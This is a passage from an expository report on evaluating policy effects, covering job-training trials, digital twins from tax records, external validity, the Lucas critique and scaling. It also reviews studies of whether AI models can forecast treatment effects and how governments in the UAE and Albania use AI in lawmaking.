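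LaLonde then replaced the control group with comparison groups from national surveys and adjusted for the differences between them and the trainees, as an analyst without a trial would have done. Before any adjustment, the men in one survey earned $15,578 more than the trainees. After he adjusted for everything he could, including age, schooling, race and past earnings, his six estimates of the effect ranged from a loss of $1,228 to a gain of $1,466, depending on the comparison group, and four were negative.

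Some of that spread was due to chance. The samples were small, and even the trial's estimate for men was too imprecise to rule out an effect of zero. But the usual checks did not show which estimates to trust. One group of women from a survey closely resembled the women in the program and had earned almost the same before it began. Comparing the two groups gave an estimated effect of about $2,900, far above the trial's estimate of $851.

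In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba seemed to show that such methods could work. They used a subset of the men with an extra year of past earnings, discarded people in the surveys who were unlike the trainees, and came close to the trial's result. Imbens and Xu (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* and found that modern methods mostly agree with one another once the two groups are similar enough to compare. But the methods generally also find that the training had an "effect" on earlier earnings, which it could not have changed. The groups must still have differed in some way that the data did not capture, so the agreement between methods did not show that they were right.

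The economist Jeffrey Smith (2000) argued that researchers had worried too much about statistical methods and too little about data. LaLonde's comparison groups, for instance, came from different labor markets than the trainees.

### Statistical twins from tax records

Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, had much better data. They linked the records of American job training programs to income tax records covering 327 million adults. For each trainee, a model predicts earnings without the program by learning from people who never joined it. The program's effect is then the average, over all trainees, of

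actual earnings − predicted earnings

The predictions use five years of earnings, the industries a person has worked in, age, sex, family and neighborhood. People rarely match exactly on all of these, so a trainee's "digital twin" is a prediction pooled from many similar people.

Chetty and colleagues checked their estimates against 37 randomized trials of 24 programs, run between 2000 and 2019. The model never used the trials' control groups. The table shows the estimated effect on yearly earnings two to five years after enrollment in three of the programs.

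| Program | Trial | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Year Up United: classes and an internship for disadvantaged young adults | $9,627 | $10,116 |
| Per Scholas: a 15-week information technology course | $8,747 | $8,497 |
| Los Angeles Paid Work Experience: subsidized jobs for people on welfare | $2,004 | $1,913 |

Across all 37 trials, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.93. The typical error was $2,073 for the digital twins and $2,126 for the trials. Trials have errors because chance can put more people with better prospects in one group.

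The tie is narrower than it sounds. An estimate's typical error combines bias and chance:

error² = bias² + chance²

Bias contributes $1,717 to the error of the digital twins, and chance contributes about $1,160. The trials have no bias, so their error of $2,126 is all due to chance. A trial with four times as many people would have an error of about $1,060, but no number of trainees could bring the error of the digital twins below $1,717. The digital twins' overall error of $2,073 also assumes that programs have more trainees outside trials than in them, which was true of the programs with data on both. With the same trainees as the trials, the digital twins had an error of $2,257. The method is therefore about as accurate as the trials researchers have run on these programs, but less accurate than a large trial would be.

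The digital twins' estimates are accurate enough to tell outstanding programs from ordinary ones, because the true effects vary widely (standard deviation $5,699). But their margin of error is about $4,100 either way, so they could not show on their own whether a program like the subsidized jobs in Los Angeles, with an estimated gain of $1,913, raised earnings.

Chetty and colleagues also applied LaLonde's approach to the same 37 trials to find out what had improved. The table gives the typical error from bias alone.

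| Method | With about as few facts as LaLonde had | With full work histories, family and neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, survey-sized sample | $4,485 | $3,365 |
| Linear regression, national tax data | $3,746 | $2,698 |
| Machine learning, national tax data | $3,279 | $1,717 |

Neither better data nor a better model would have been enough alone. Smith's point about labor markets also holds up. With few facts, most of the improvement from the first row to the second came from comparing trainees with people of similar ages in the same counties, and little came from the larger sample.

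The digital-twin method works for job training because past earnings are a good guide to future earnings. It is much less certain to work where officials or applicants act on something the records leave out. Chetty and colleagues cite a study of Facebook advertising in which similar methods were badly biased despite enormous amounts of data, because the data lacked the bidding information that determined who saw each advertisement. Los Angeles County's comparison of people who did and did not enroll in its homelessness program may have the same weakness. Chetty and colleagues say that using digital twins in another field requires trials from that field to measure the bias. They also leave open whether the method can work for young people and recent immigrants, who lack a long work history.

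Chetty leads an organization that uses these methods to invest in training programs, which is a reason for other researchers to repeat the comparison. Several states are already supplying data on their own programs in a pilot, according to Social Finance Institute's *Using Big Data to Understand What Works*.

### The same program somewhere else

A program's results in one city may not carry over to another. Researchers call this the problem of external validity. Vivalt (2020) studied it using 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development program, such as cash transfers to poor families. Most of the evaluations were randomized trials, so confounding was not the main concern.

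The results varied a great deal even for the same kind of program and the same outcome. According to a summary in *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design, earlier results correctly predicted the direction of the effect in others only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The typical error in the predicted size of the effect was about two and a half times the average effect.

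Those percentages look worse when the effects are small, so the error in SD is also useful. Vivalt (2026) calculates it from the same collection in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, a paper mainly about AI forecasts of effects. She left out one paper at a time and predicted its result by pooling the other papers on the same program and outcome, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The median error was 0.093 SD, about half the effect of rent grants on homelessness in Santa Clara County. The mean error was 0.170 SD, because some predictions were far off. Part of this error comes from chance in the omitted study and would remain even if the program worked equally well everywhere.

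Some of the variation is related to who runs the program. Vivalt found that programs run by governments had smaller effects than those run by researchers or charities, even among studies of similar size. In an experiment in Kenya, Tessa Bold and colleagues compared schools where a charity hired an extra teacher on a short-term contract with schools where the government did. Pupils' test scores rose significantly with the charity's teachers but not at all with the government's, although the contracts were the same. A ministry that copies a charity's successful program should therefore expect smaller effects.

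Even a single organization's results can change from place to place and year to year. Chetty and colleagues estimate that Year Up United raised yearly earnings by $5,198 for people who enrolled in 2007, $12,000 for those in 2017, and $9,077 for those in 2022. In one city the gain grew from $3,781 to $13,247 over those 15 years, while in another it stayed at about $6,800. If a site's true effect is one standard deviation above the average, the 2013–2014 trial result would differ from it by about $7,050, more than three times the typical error of a digital twins estimate for that site.

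But a digital twins estimate requires people who have already been through the program at that site, and it then takes two years or more to see what they earn. The estimate can help a city decide whether to keep paying for a program, but a city still deciding whether to start one has to rely on results from elsewhere.

### Early successes and published successes

Early results often overstate how well a program will work in new places, because the places that try it first tend to suit it. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), by the economist Hunt Allcott, examined a program in which the company Opower mailed households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbors'. Utility companies tested the program in 111 randomized trials with 8.6 million households. Predictions from the first 10 sites, using detailed household data, substantially overstated the energy savings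 at the next 101.

Utilities in environmentally minded areas had signed up first, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also began with their heaviest energy users, who had more to cut. Each early trial measured its own effect correctly, so a larger sample at the same ten sites would only have made the wrong forecast look more certain.

Journals add their own bias. *RCTs to Scale* (2022), by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, compares published trials of nudges, which are small changes such as a reworded letter or a reminder, with 126 trials by two American "nudge units" that run such experiments for government agencies. The published nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In the nudge units' trials, which covered 23 million people, the average gain was 1.4 points.

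DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Suppose a nudge truly raises take-up by 1.4 points, but a trial is so small that only a gain of about 8 points or more would be statistically significant. Most such trials will find nothing significant and may never appear in a journal. Any significant gain that does get published will be more than five times the true effect. Most of the remaining gap came from differences in the nudges themselves.

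The nudge units' figures avoid publication bias because DellaVigna and Linos had all the trials, including the failures. A gain of 1.4 points is still worthwhile for a letter that costs almost nothing. But a model trained only on journal results would predict a gain about six times as large for the next letter, and it would pass a holdout test on other published trials because they share the same bias. To correct this, governments would have to publish the results of every trial they run.

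### When the rule changes, people change too

Even an unbiased result from the right city can mislead if the new policy gives people a reason to behave differently. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), and economists now call it the Lucas critique. The standard example is inflation. Suppose that unemployment, in percent, follows

unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation)

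When inflation is higher than people expect, firms hire more, because prices rise before wages do. Suppose people expect 2% inflation, and unemployment is 5% in years when they are right and 3% in years when inflation reaches 4%. A government that sees this pattern in the records might aim for 4% inflation every year. But people will come to expect 4%, and unemployment will return to 5% with inflation twice as high as before. The pattern was real, and a model fitted to it would have predicted well on holdout data from the same period, but it held only while people's expectations stayed the same.

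Rent grants could fail in a similar way. Suppose a city with 10,000 eviction filings a year gives $3,000 grants to a few hundred tenants by lottery. The grants work well, so the city promises one to every tenant who faces an eviction filing and budgets $30 million. A filing now guarantees the landlord $3,000, so some landlords will file after the first missed payment instead of waiting two or three months. Some of the tenants they file against would have caught up on their own. If filings double, the program will cost $60 million, and many of the extra grants will prevent no eviction.

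The lottery could not have shown this, because no landlord could count on a grant. A similar problem arises when publishing a forecast changes the outcome it predicts, except that here people respond to the rule.

### Small classes in California

When a policy is extended from a trial to everyone, there may also not be enough of what made the trial work. In the late 1980s, a trial in Tennessee randomly assigned more than 11,000 young children to classes of different sizes. Those in classes of 13 to 17 scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on tests than those in classes of 22 to 25. Partly because of this result, California began paying schools in 1996 to cut classes in the earliest grades from nearly 30 children to no more than 20, at a cost of more than $1 billion a year.

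The 79 schools in the Tennessee trial could find enough teachers, but California needed tens of thousands of new ones almost at once. Within two years, the share of California teachers in these grades who lacked full credentials rose from about 2% to more than 12%. Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin (2009) found that smaller classes did raise test scores in California, other things being equal. But the rush to hire seems to have lowered the quality of teaching in schools that served mostly Black children, which offset some or all of the benefit there.

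The California policy was therefore not a complete failure, and it never copied Tennessee exactly, since its small classes were larger. But the Tennessee trial measured the effect of smaller classes with a normal supply of teachers, and no amount of data from it could have shown what a statewide teacher shortage would do. California's policy was also hard to evaluate because nearly every school reduced its class sizes within a few years, leaving few large classes for comparison.

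Job training results may also fail to carry over when a program grows. Chetty and colleagues' method assumes that one person's earnings do not depend on whether others take the course. This is reasonable when a city trains a few hundred computer technicians, but if it trained 50,000, many of them would compete for the same jobs.

### Learning about a law before passing it

Lucas's answer was to model the reasons for people's choices, because those reasons may stay the same when the rules change. Economists call models of this kind structural models. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) tested one on a Mexican program that paid poor families to keep their children in school. They fitted their model of parents' decisions to data from families who did not receive the payments, then used it to predict the payments' effects. The predictions tracked the results of the program's randomized trial.

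Humphries and colleagues fitted a structural model of landlords to rent ledgers, so a city could use it to predict when landlords would file if every filing brought a grant. The prediction's accuracy would depend on whether the model describes landlords' motives correctly. Todd and Wolpin's success is encouraging, but it is one case, and a city should have more confidence in a structural model that has correctly predicted the result of a trial.

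Pooling many trials helps in a different way, by showing how much results vary and what they vary with. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* combines 56 randomized American studies. On average, being offered a place in a program raised employment by two to three percentage points, far less than results from the best-known programs suggest. In the 2020 study, Vivalt explained an appreciable part of the variation in results by accounting for differences between the studies.

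Chetty and colleagues found one such difference within Year Up United. The program raised yearly earnings by about $3,000 where fewer than 31% of trainees went straight into full-time jobs in the field they had trained for, and by about $10,000 where at least 80% did. They do not claim that placement caused the difference, and in the worst case bias in their estimates could account for most of it. Still, the finding gives a city reason to ask local employers how many trainees they would hire before paying for a course.

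Pooling trials cannot correct for conditions absent from all of them. Pooled results from Allcott's ten early sites still led to a wrong prediction for the next 101. The Anthropic review raises the question of whether retraining would still work if the labor market were severely disrupted, and past trials provide only indirect evidence on this.

The most direct remedy is to run the trial at a scale where shortages and competition would appear. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) did this with a French program that helped young, educated people find work. They randomly assigned 235 local areas to offer the program to none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the eligible job seekers. Those who got help were more likely to find a stable job within eight months. But part of this gain came at the expense of job seekers who did not get help, especially where jobs were scarce,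 and the program seems to have had very little net benefit. In an ordinary trial, the losses of those who did not get help would have made the program look more effective than it was.

List (2026), in *The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs*, uses the term "voltage drops" for the loss of effect when a program grows. He recommends designing the pilot around the conditions the program will face at full scale. For California, that would have meant testing small classes taught by the kind of teachers the state would have to hire.

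A government that has already decided on a policy can still learn from it by introducing it in stages and choosing by lottery which areas go first. Mexico did this with its school payments. Some villages started about a year and a half before others, which served as the control group until their own payments began. A state could introduce rent grants in the same way, county by county, and see within months whether landlords had begun to file earlier. The counties should be large, and the state should promise to keep the grants for several years, because landlords have little reason to change their habits for a program they expect to end soon.

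## Untried policies: can AI models forecast their effects?

A government can learn what a policy does by introducing it in stages, but only after deciding to try it. A council still debating rent grants wants to know how many evictions they would prevent, and some policies have never been tried anywhere. AI forecasters can give an estimate in minutes, but their good record at predicting events does not show that they can predict what a policy would change.

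### What follows a policy and what it causes

Alexander uses an American election to explain the difference between conditional and causal forecasts. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. This question calls for a conditional forecast, the probability of an outcome given that some event happens. The answer could be yes even if the Democrats do no harm, because a bad economy under a Republican president would help them win and might then last into 2027. A voter needs a causal forecast, in this case a forecast of the effect of a Democratic victory on the economy.

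The two can differ widely, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before an election, and the winner has no effect on it.

| Economy before the election | Chance that the opposition wins | Chance of a bad economy a year later, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 40% | 20% |

In 100 such elections, the opposition wins 60, and a bad economy follows 32 of those wins, or 53%. It loses 40, and a bad economy follows 13 of those losses, or about 33%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but the opposition does not cause the 20-point gap between them.

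The gap disappears if one compares only elections that began with the same economy. In general, the causal forecast is the sum, over every situation z that might exist beforehand, of

P(z) × [P(outcome given the policy and z) − P(outcome given no policy and z)]

An AI forecaster could therefore build a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no facts about the situation would give 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to work through but manageable for a machine. Alexander reports that at least one company already tries something like this, but that there are no studies of how well it works.

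The method works only if the situation z includes every important confounder, such as motivation in the case of job training, and leaves out anything the policy itself changes. If rent grants work by stopping landlords from filing for eviction, comparing only cities with the same number of filings would hide the benefit.

AI models may also be bad at the conditional forecasts. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found in a test in about late 2025 that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions but expected it to improve gradually. He gives no figures, and the models tested are now old, so the institute's next test, due within a few months, should be more informative.

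Causal forecasts are harder to score, because no country can both pass and reject the same law. The institute plans to test them in *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to measure the decision's effect. They can then check whether an AI forecaster confuses that effect with a conditional forecast. But doing well in the game would not show that a forecaster can predict how landlords respond to grants.

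Randomized trials are a better test of that kind of knowledge, because each one measures a causal effect. Several research groups have asked AI models to predict the results of trials.

### Predicting the results of experiments

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to predict the results of 70 survey experiments, which had measured 469 effects on nearly 120,000 Americans. In experiments like these, some participants read a message, others don't, and everyone answers the same questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 the messages and descriptions of hypothetical respondents, and asked how such people would answer. The predicted effect was the difference between the simulated groups' answers.

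The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just reproducing memorized results. But Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that the model's estimates were about twice the size of the real effects. The correlation doesn't show this error because doubling every forecast leaves it unchanged. A health department could use such forecasts to choose between two vaccination messages, but not to decide whether the better one was worth its cost.

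Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments at once. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the 606 effects, though about as well as experts' pooled forecasts did. One likely reason for the lower correlations is that the treatments in a megastudy usually share a goal, so their effects differ less and are harder to rank.

Vivalt gave AI models the plans that economists had registered for their studies and asked them to predict each effect directly, without simulating respondents. For example, the models had to predict how many percentage points a pricing scheme would add to the share of a shop's visitors who bought something. The models could not search the internet, and Vivalt scored each one only on papers whose results first appeared after its training data ended.

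Her main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested on 862 of them, from 21 papers. The table gives the average squared error on those questions, measured in SD.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | After removing chance error in the results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.1, an older model | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
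| No effect | 0.040 | 0.038 |

The last column covers the 19 papers that reported enough to make the correction. Taking square roots of its figures, the true effects were typically about 0.20 SD in size, and Astra's forecasts were off by about 0.12 SD. For homelessness in Santa Clara County, 0.12 SD would be 2.4 percentage points, and the rent grants there reduced homelessness by 3.8 points. A forecast with that error would probably have shown that the grants helped, but it could easily have overstated or understated the reduction by half.

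Before the correction, Astra's forecasts had 39% less squared error than predicting the average effect in the other papers. By the same measure, the best entry in the contest to predict families' lives achieved a 23% reduction on the most predictable of the contest's six outcomes. Treatment effects may be easier to predict than lives because each effect is an average over many people, so much of the individual luck cancels out.

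Vivalt also asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time, but GPT-5.1's were too narrow and contained it only 65% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so a government could use the ranges to decide which policies most need a trial.

Some of the registered plans contained pilot results or other figures that might have helped Astra. When Vivalt left out the papers with those plans, Astra's error rose to 0.025, still about 40% lower than the 0.042 from using the average of the other papers.

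It is less clear that AI forecasts better than a summary of past trials of the same program. In Vivalt's older collection of development programs, pooling the other trials gave a mean squared error of 0.095, more than four times Astra's. But effects in that collection were larger, which left more room for error. After she rescaled them to match, the error fell to 0.035, and the difference from Astra's was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). A city considering a program with a dozen good trials should therefore still start from those trials, and AI forecasts should help most with policies that have not been tested.

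The usual alternative for those policies is human judgment. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. They found that people overestimate treatment effects, much as GPT-4 did, but that the average of their forecasts is quite predictive. Expertise in a field did not make forecasts more accurate, and more confident people tended to be less accurate. The study also showed how to improve such forecasts by shrinking them toward zero and giving more weight to people with good track records.

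In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts by GPT-4 and 119 experts for one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the actual effects at 0.89, and the experts' pooled forecasts at 0.87. Bickley notes that, in the *Nature* study, combining AI and human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. An agency that already asks experts for predictions could therefore average in an AI forecast at almost no cost.

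### Simulated patients in Ghana and Sweden

Simulated people were much worse at forecasting the effects of two real vaccination campaigns. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) used trials of ways to promote COVID-19 vaccination in rural Ghana and in Sweden. In Ghana, villagers watched a short video, and some of the videos offered about $3 or $10 for getting vaccinated. In Sweden, some adults were promised about $24, and others got information or other nudges. Official records showed who was vaccinated.

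The researchers described each participant to an AI model and asked for the chance that the person would get vaccinated. They used GPT-4o (a 2024 model) and four smaller models that anyone can download. They tested the smaller models as released, after training on related studies, and after training on a pilot sample of 20% of the trial. The table shows effects on vaccination, in percentage points, for participants whose data was not used to train any of the models.

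| | Sweden, $24 | Ghana, $3 | Ghana, $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effect | 4.7 | 13.3 | 11.2 |
| Models as released | 0.2 to 8.4 | −39.2 to 11.2 | −36.1 to 9.5 |
| Smaller models trained on related studies | −5.0 to 45.1 | −13.0 to 13.5 | −14.8 to 11.3 |
| Smaller models trained on the pilot | 1.6 to 2.8 | 1.8 to 6.6 | −5.4 to 3.4 |
| The pilot's own result | 2.6 | 22.4 | −6.9 |

Without pilot data, the models were unreliable. Their estimates of vaccination rates were off by as much as 75 points, and they often conflicted on whether a payment would help or hurt. GPT-4o's estimate for the Swedish payment was close, at 4.2 points, but the model may have learned the published result during training.

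Training on the pilot data corrected most of the models' predicted vaccination rates but did not enable them to predict the treatments' effects. In Sweden, the trained models' errors across the five treatments were typically 2.3 to 3.0 points, no better than the 2.3-point error from assuming that no treatment had any effect. In Ghana, the models mostly learned which villages in the pilot had high vaccination rates, which did not help them predict the effects of payments in other villages.

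However, these two trials measured the effects too imprecisely to show that the pilot-trained models were useless. Because of chance differences among the participants, even someone who knew the true effects could have had an error of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana. The trials do show that nobody could have relied on the untrained models, and they provide no evidence that the pilot-trained models learned more than the pilot contained.

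In Sweden, the pilot-trained models predicted fairly well which individuals would get vaccinated, even though they missed the payment's effect. This can happen because a treatment effect is a small part of what determines any one person's decision. If a model misses all of a five-percentage-point effect, its Brier score for the treated group worsens by only 0.05², or 0.0025. A simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccination predicted individuals about as well as the pilot-trained models did.

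### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Developers often check a simulation by asking whether its answers resemble those of real people. Li and Ji (2026) tested whether this check works in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They used an experiment on climate change with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Participants read one of 11 messages or none. They then reported their beliefs and their support for climate policies, and could do a task that got trees planted.

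The simulated answers were about as close to individual people's real answers as predictions from standard regressions trained on human data. But the errors in the estimated effects were about nine percentage points, compared with a little over four for the regressions. Across countries, the closeness of the simulated answers to the real ones had almost no relation to the accuracy of the estimated effects, with a correlation of 0.10.

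Choosing the most realistic simulation could even increase the error in the estimated effects. Showing the models real answers from similar people gave the most realistic results but increased this error in eight of nine comparisons. Claude 3 Haiku's error for tree planting rose from 8 points to 44. Asking the models to reason first about a person's values and beliefs reduced the error in eight of nine comparisons, but a developer who looked only at realism would not have chosen that method.

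A recent model of pension choices in China has passed only a test of the first kind. More than 300 million people in China do flexible work, such as gig jobs, and can choose whether to pay into a public pension. Li, Liu and colleagues trained a language model to predict who pays in and which of two plans they choose, in *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (2026). Its main score, a weighted average of two F1 scores, was 0.93 on held-out data from the survey it was trained on and averaged 0.75 on four other surveys.

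The researchers propose using the model to simulate changes in contributions and subsidies, but leave testing those simulations to future work. The model's high score is weak evidence of how those tests would turn out, because its inputs include whether each worker has paid in before, and people tend to continue as before. If the government halved the minimum contribution, it would mainly want to know how many people who had never paid would start. The Lucas critique applies to this kind of change.

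Another study did test real rule changes, though on a social network and not in a country. Weibo, a large Chinese platform, lets users attach corrections to misleading posts and has changed the rules several times, for instance by starting to pay for approved corrections. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked AI models and human forecasters to predict the effects of five of these changes. For each change, they had to say whether measures such as the number of corrections would rise, fall or stay about the same compared with the earlier trend. GPT-6 Astra was right 67% of the time on 40 questions. Twelve human forecasters averaged 50%, the other three AI models scored between 39% and 53%, and guessing would give about 33%.

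The language models did badly at a more detailed task, setting the parameters of a simulation of Weibo's users that then forecast daily activity. No model's forecasts had an average correlation above 0.16 with actual activity on any measure. Astra's 67% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 40 questions about five events amount to far fewer than 40 independent tests, and all five changes happened before Astra's training data ended. Fan and colleagues also caution that other events could have caused the changes in activity. So even the correct answers may not have been correct causal forecasts.

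### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because the models had different tasks. Vivalt's models estimated each effect directly and could reason at length first. Batistoni and colleagues had models answer as one simulated person after another, without such reasoning, and then compared the groups. If two simulated vaccination rates are each off by ten points in opposite directions, the estimated effect is off by 20, whereas a direct forecast can be accurate without getting either rate right.

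But simulation can't be the whole problem, since Ashokkumar and colleagues also simulated respondents and ranked effects well. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), copies of GPT-4o discussed foreign-policy decisions in small groups, as people had done in earlier experiments. The simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons, although their sizes differed.

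The models also differed in ability. Most of the bad results come from small or old models, including all those in the vaccination and climate studies. Newer models can do much better: in Lippert and colleagues' study, the correlation between forecasts and results was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.89 for GPT-4. Vivalt's results improved more gradually, mostly between GPT-5.1 and the models after it. Astra might simulate Ghanaian villagers much better than GPT-4o, but somebody would have to test it.

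Models that forecast the results of survey experiments well may be worse at forecasting behavior. In a survey experiment, the model reads the same words as the participants, and the outcome is also text. Whether people get vaccinated also depends on things like the distance to a clinic and what the neighbors do. In Li and Ji's study, errors were largest for tree planting, the only outcome that required people to do something. Tree planting's correlation with belief in climate change was 0.11 among real people but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's basic simulation. The simulated people seem to have acted on their opinions much more than real people do. A city that simulated its tenants might similarly overestimate how many would apply for a grant they said they wanted.

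Vivalt's papers include many field experiments on behavior, such as job search and taking HIV medication, so direct forecasts by newer models cover more than opinions. Older models also had some success with behavior. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a study in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome for about 78% of published field experiments, though it did worse on studies about gender or outside the West. Some of those results may have been in its training data.

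Finally, a forecaster can be good on average and still fail in a particular trial. If between a fifth and four-fifths of people get vaccinated, one SD is 40 to 50 percentage points. Astra's typical error of 0.12 SD would then be about five or six points, which is larger than the effect of the Swedish payment. Astra could therefore forecast as well as it did for Vivalt and still be too inaccurate to help Sweden decide whether to pay people. Its errors were also very large for a few papers, which raised the mean error, ignoring direction, to 0.098 SD, compared with a median of 0.053. A government deciding on a single policy can't know in advance whether the error will be that large in its own case, although a wide forecast range would be a warning.

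An average effect also doesn't show who benefits. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 combinations of a treatment and a personal trait. Human responses to the treatment clearly depended on the trait in six combinations, while simulated responses did so in 11, none of which were among those six. *The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. A city might therefore use AI to estimate whether rent grants work on average, but these results give it no reason to trust a simulation to identify the tenants who would gain most.

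### From experiments to laws

National laws are probably harder to forecast than the experiments in Vivalt's sample. In their registered plans, economists state what they will do, to whom, and what they will measure. A bill leaves open many of the details that will determine its effect, such as how strictly officials will enforce it. AI models drew 14,103 questions from the economists' plans, but only 1,459 passed the checks, mostly because the others had no clear match in the published results. Vivalt acknowledges that well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast, and errors did tend to be smaller when the plan was longer.

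A trial also leaves most of society unchanged, whereas a law can change prices and expectations or create shortages, as California's class-size policy did. And many trials have small effects, so a cautious forecaster who predicts effects close to zero will be fairly accurate. The same caution could be harmful with laws, because governments most need warning of the few that will have large or unexpected effects.

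Two of Vivalt's 36 papers did study real rules: bans on phones in schools, and limits on buying sugary drinks with American food aid. Neither rule was assigned by chance, so the researchers compared how outcomes changed in places with and without each rule. Two papers are far too few to show how well AI forecasts the effects of laws, but they show how a larger test could work.

American states often pass similar laws in different years, so researchers could test forecasts of a law's effect by comparing places with and without it. Before each law took effect, the organizers would publish the outcomes they planned to measure, the places they would compare and the date of the final count. AI systems, superforecasters and the responsible officials would then all forecast the law's effect. The organizers would compare the forecasters' errors with the errors from assuming no effect and from using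 the average effect of similar past laws. To avoid favoring well-studied successes, they should choose the laws from a complete list before anyone knows the results. They should also ask about possible harms, such as landlords filing for eviction earlier, and measure some effects again after several years.

The Social Science Prediction Platform, which collected the forecasts that DellaVigna and Vivalt analyzed, has already asked people to predict the effects of laws that require adult websites to check visitors' ages. AI systems could answer the same questions. A test of their forecasts would need many laws, because even 21 papers were too few to show clearly that Astra was better than pooling past trials. Measured effects of laws are also likely to be less precise than the results of a good trial, which would make it harder to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

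Such a test would still leave out laws that apply to a whole country at once, such as a change in the national pension age, unless some group was exempt or came under the law later. Without a comparison group, nobody can measure the law's effects accurately enough to score the forecast. A government considering such a law could at best choose a forecaster with a good record on smaller laws and ask it which of the law's effects are hardest to predict.

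## Lawmaking and government: where AI advice is used and what role the evidence supports

Governments already use language models in lawmaking without proof that AI can forecast a law's effects, but they mostly use them to draft text and sort public comments. The most ambitious plan to forecast those effects, in the United Arab Emirates, is still in development.

### What governments use AI for

| System | Main job | Who signs off | Known test of its advice |
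|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati regulatory intelligence system (in development) | Drafting laws and simulating their effects | Human legislators | None |
| Albania's Diella | Answering citizens' questions, with procurement work planned | Officials, with the prime minister responsible | None |
| US Transportation Department's version of Gemini | Drafting rules | Department staff, then the White House | None |
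| Britain's Consult | Sorting responses to consultations | Officials | Yes, against officials' own sorting |

In April 2025, the Emirati government announced its system and a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run it. According to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025), the system will link a map of the country's laws to government databases, draft new laws, simulate their impact in advance and measure it afterwards. Human legislators will still approve and issue every law. UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) adds a "digital twin", a live copy of the whole legal system that would simulate the effects of laws on the economy and society.

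Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports a November speech by Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general. She hopes to open the system to legislators and government bodies in 2027 and to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Accuracy matters more than speed, because a wrong forecast is no help even if it is fast, but the government has not announced a similar target for the accuracy of the simulations.

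A new UAE decree-law allows AI to assist federal bodies but not to take over their discretion, and it requires people to review what AI produces (Al Bayan, *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية*, 2026). Agencies must also tell people when AI played a substantial part in a decision that affects their legal position. But the decree exempts tools that only generate content, analyze information or make suggestions. A simple tool that forecasts a law's effects might therefore escape review, although a bad forecast could affect far more people than a bad decision about one permit.

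In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a chatbot from the government's online services portal, as a cabinet minister. Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award all public tenders. But the decree appointing the cabinet left Diella out and made Rama responsible for it, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Five months later, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that Diella was still a chatbot.

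The government has since described a more modest role for Diella. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama presents a procurement system that his government is about to start building. Diella would collect a company's documents from over 40 public registers and help prepare specifications and evaluate bids, but people would make the decisions. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. Although a program cannot take bribes, corrupt officials can still rig its choice of winner if they control the specifications or the data.

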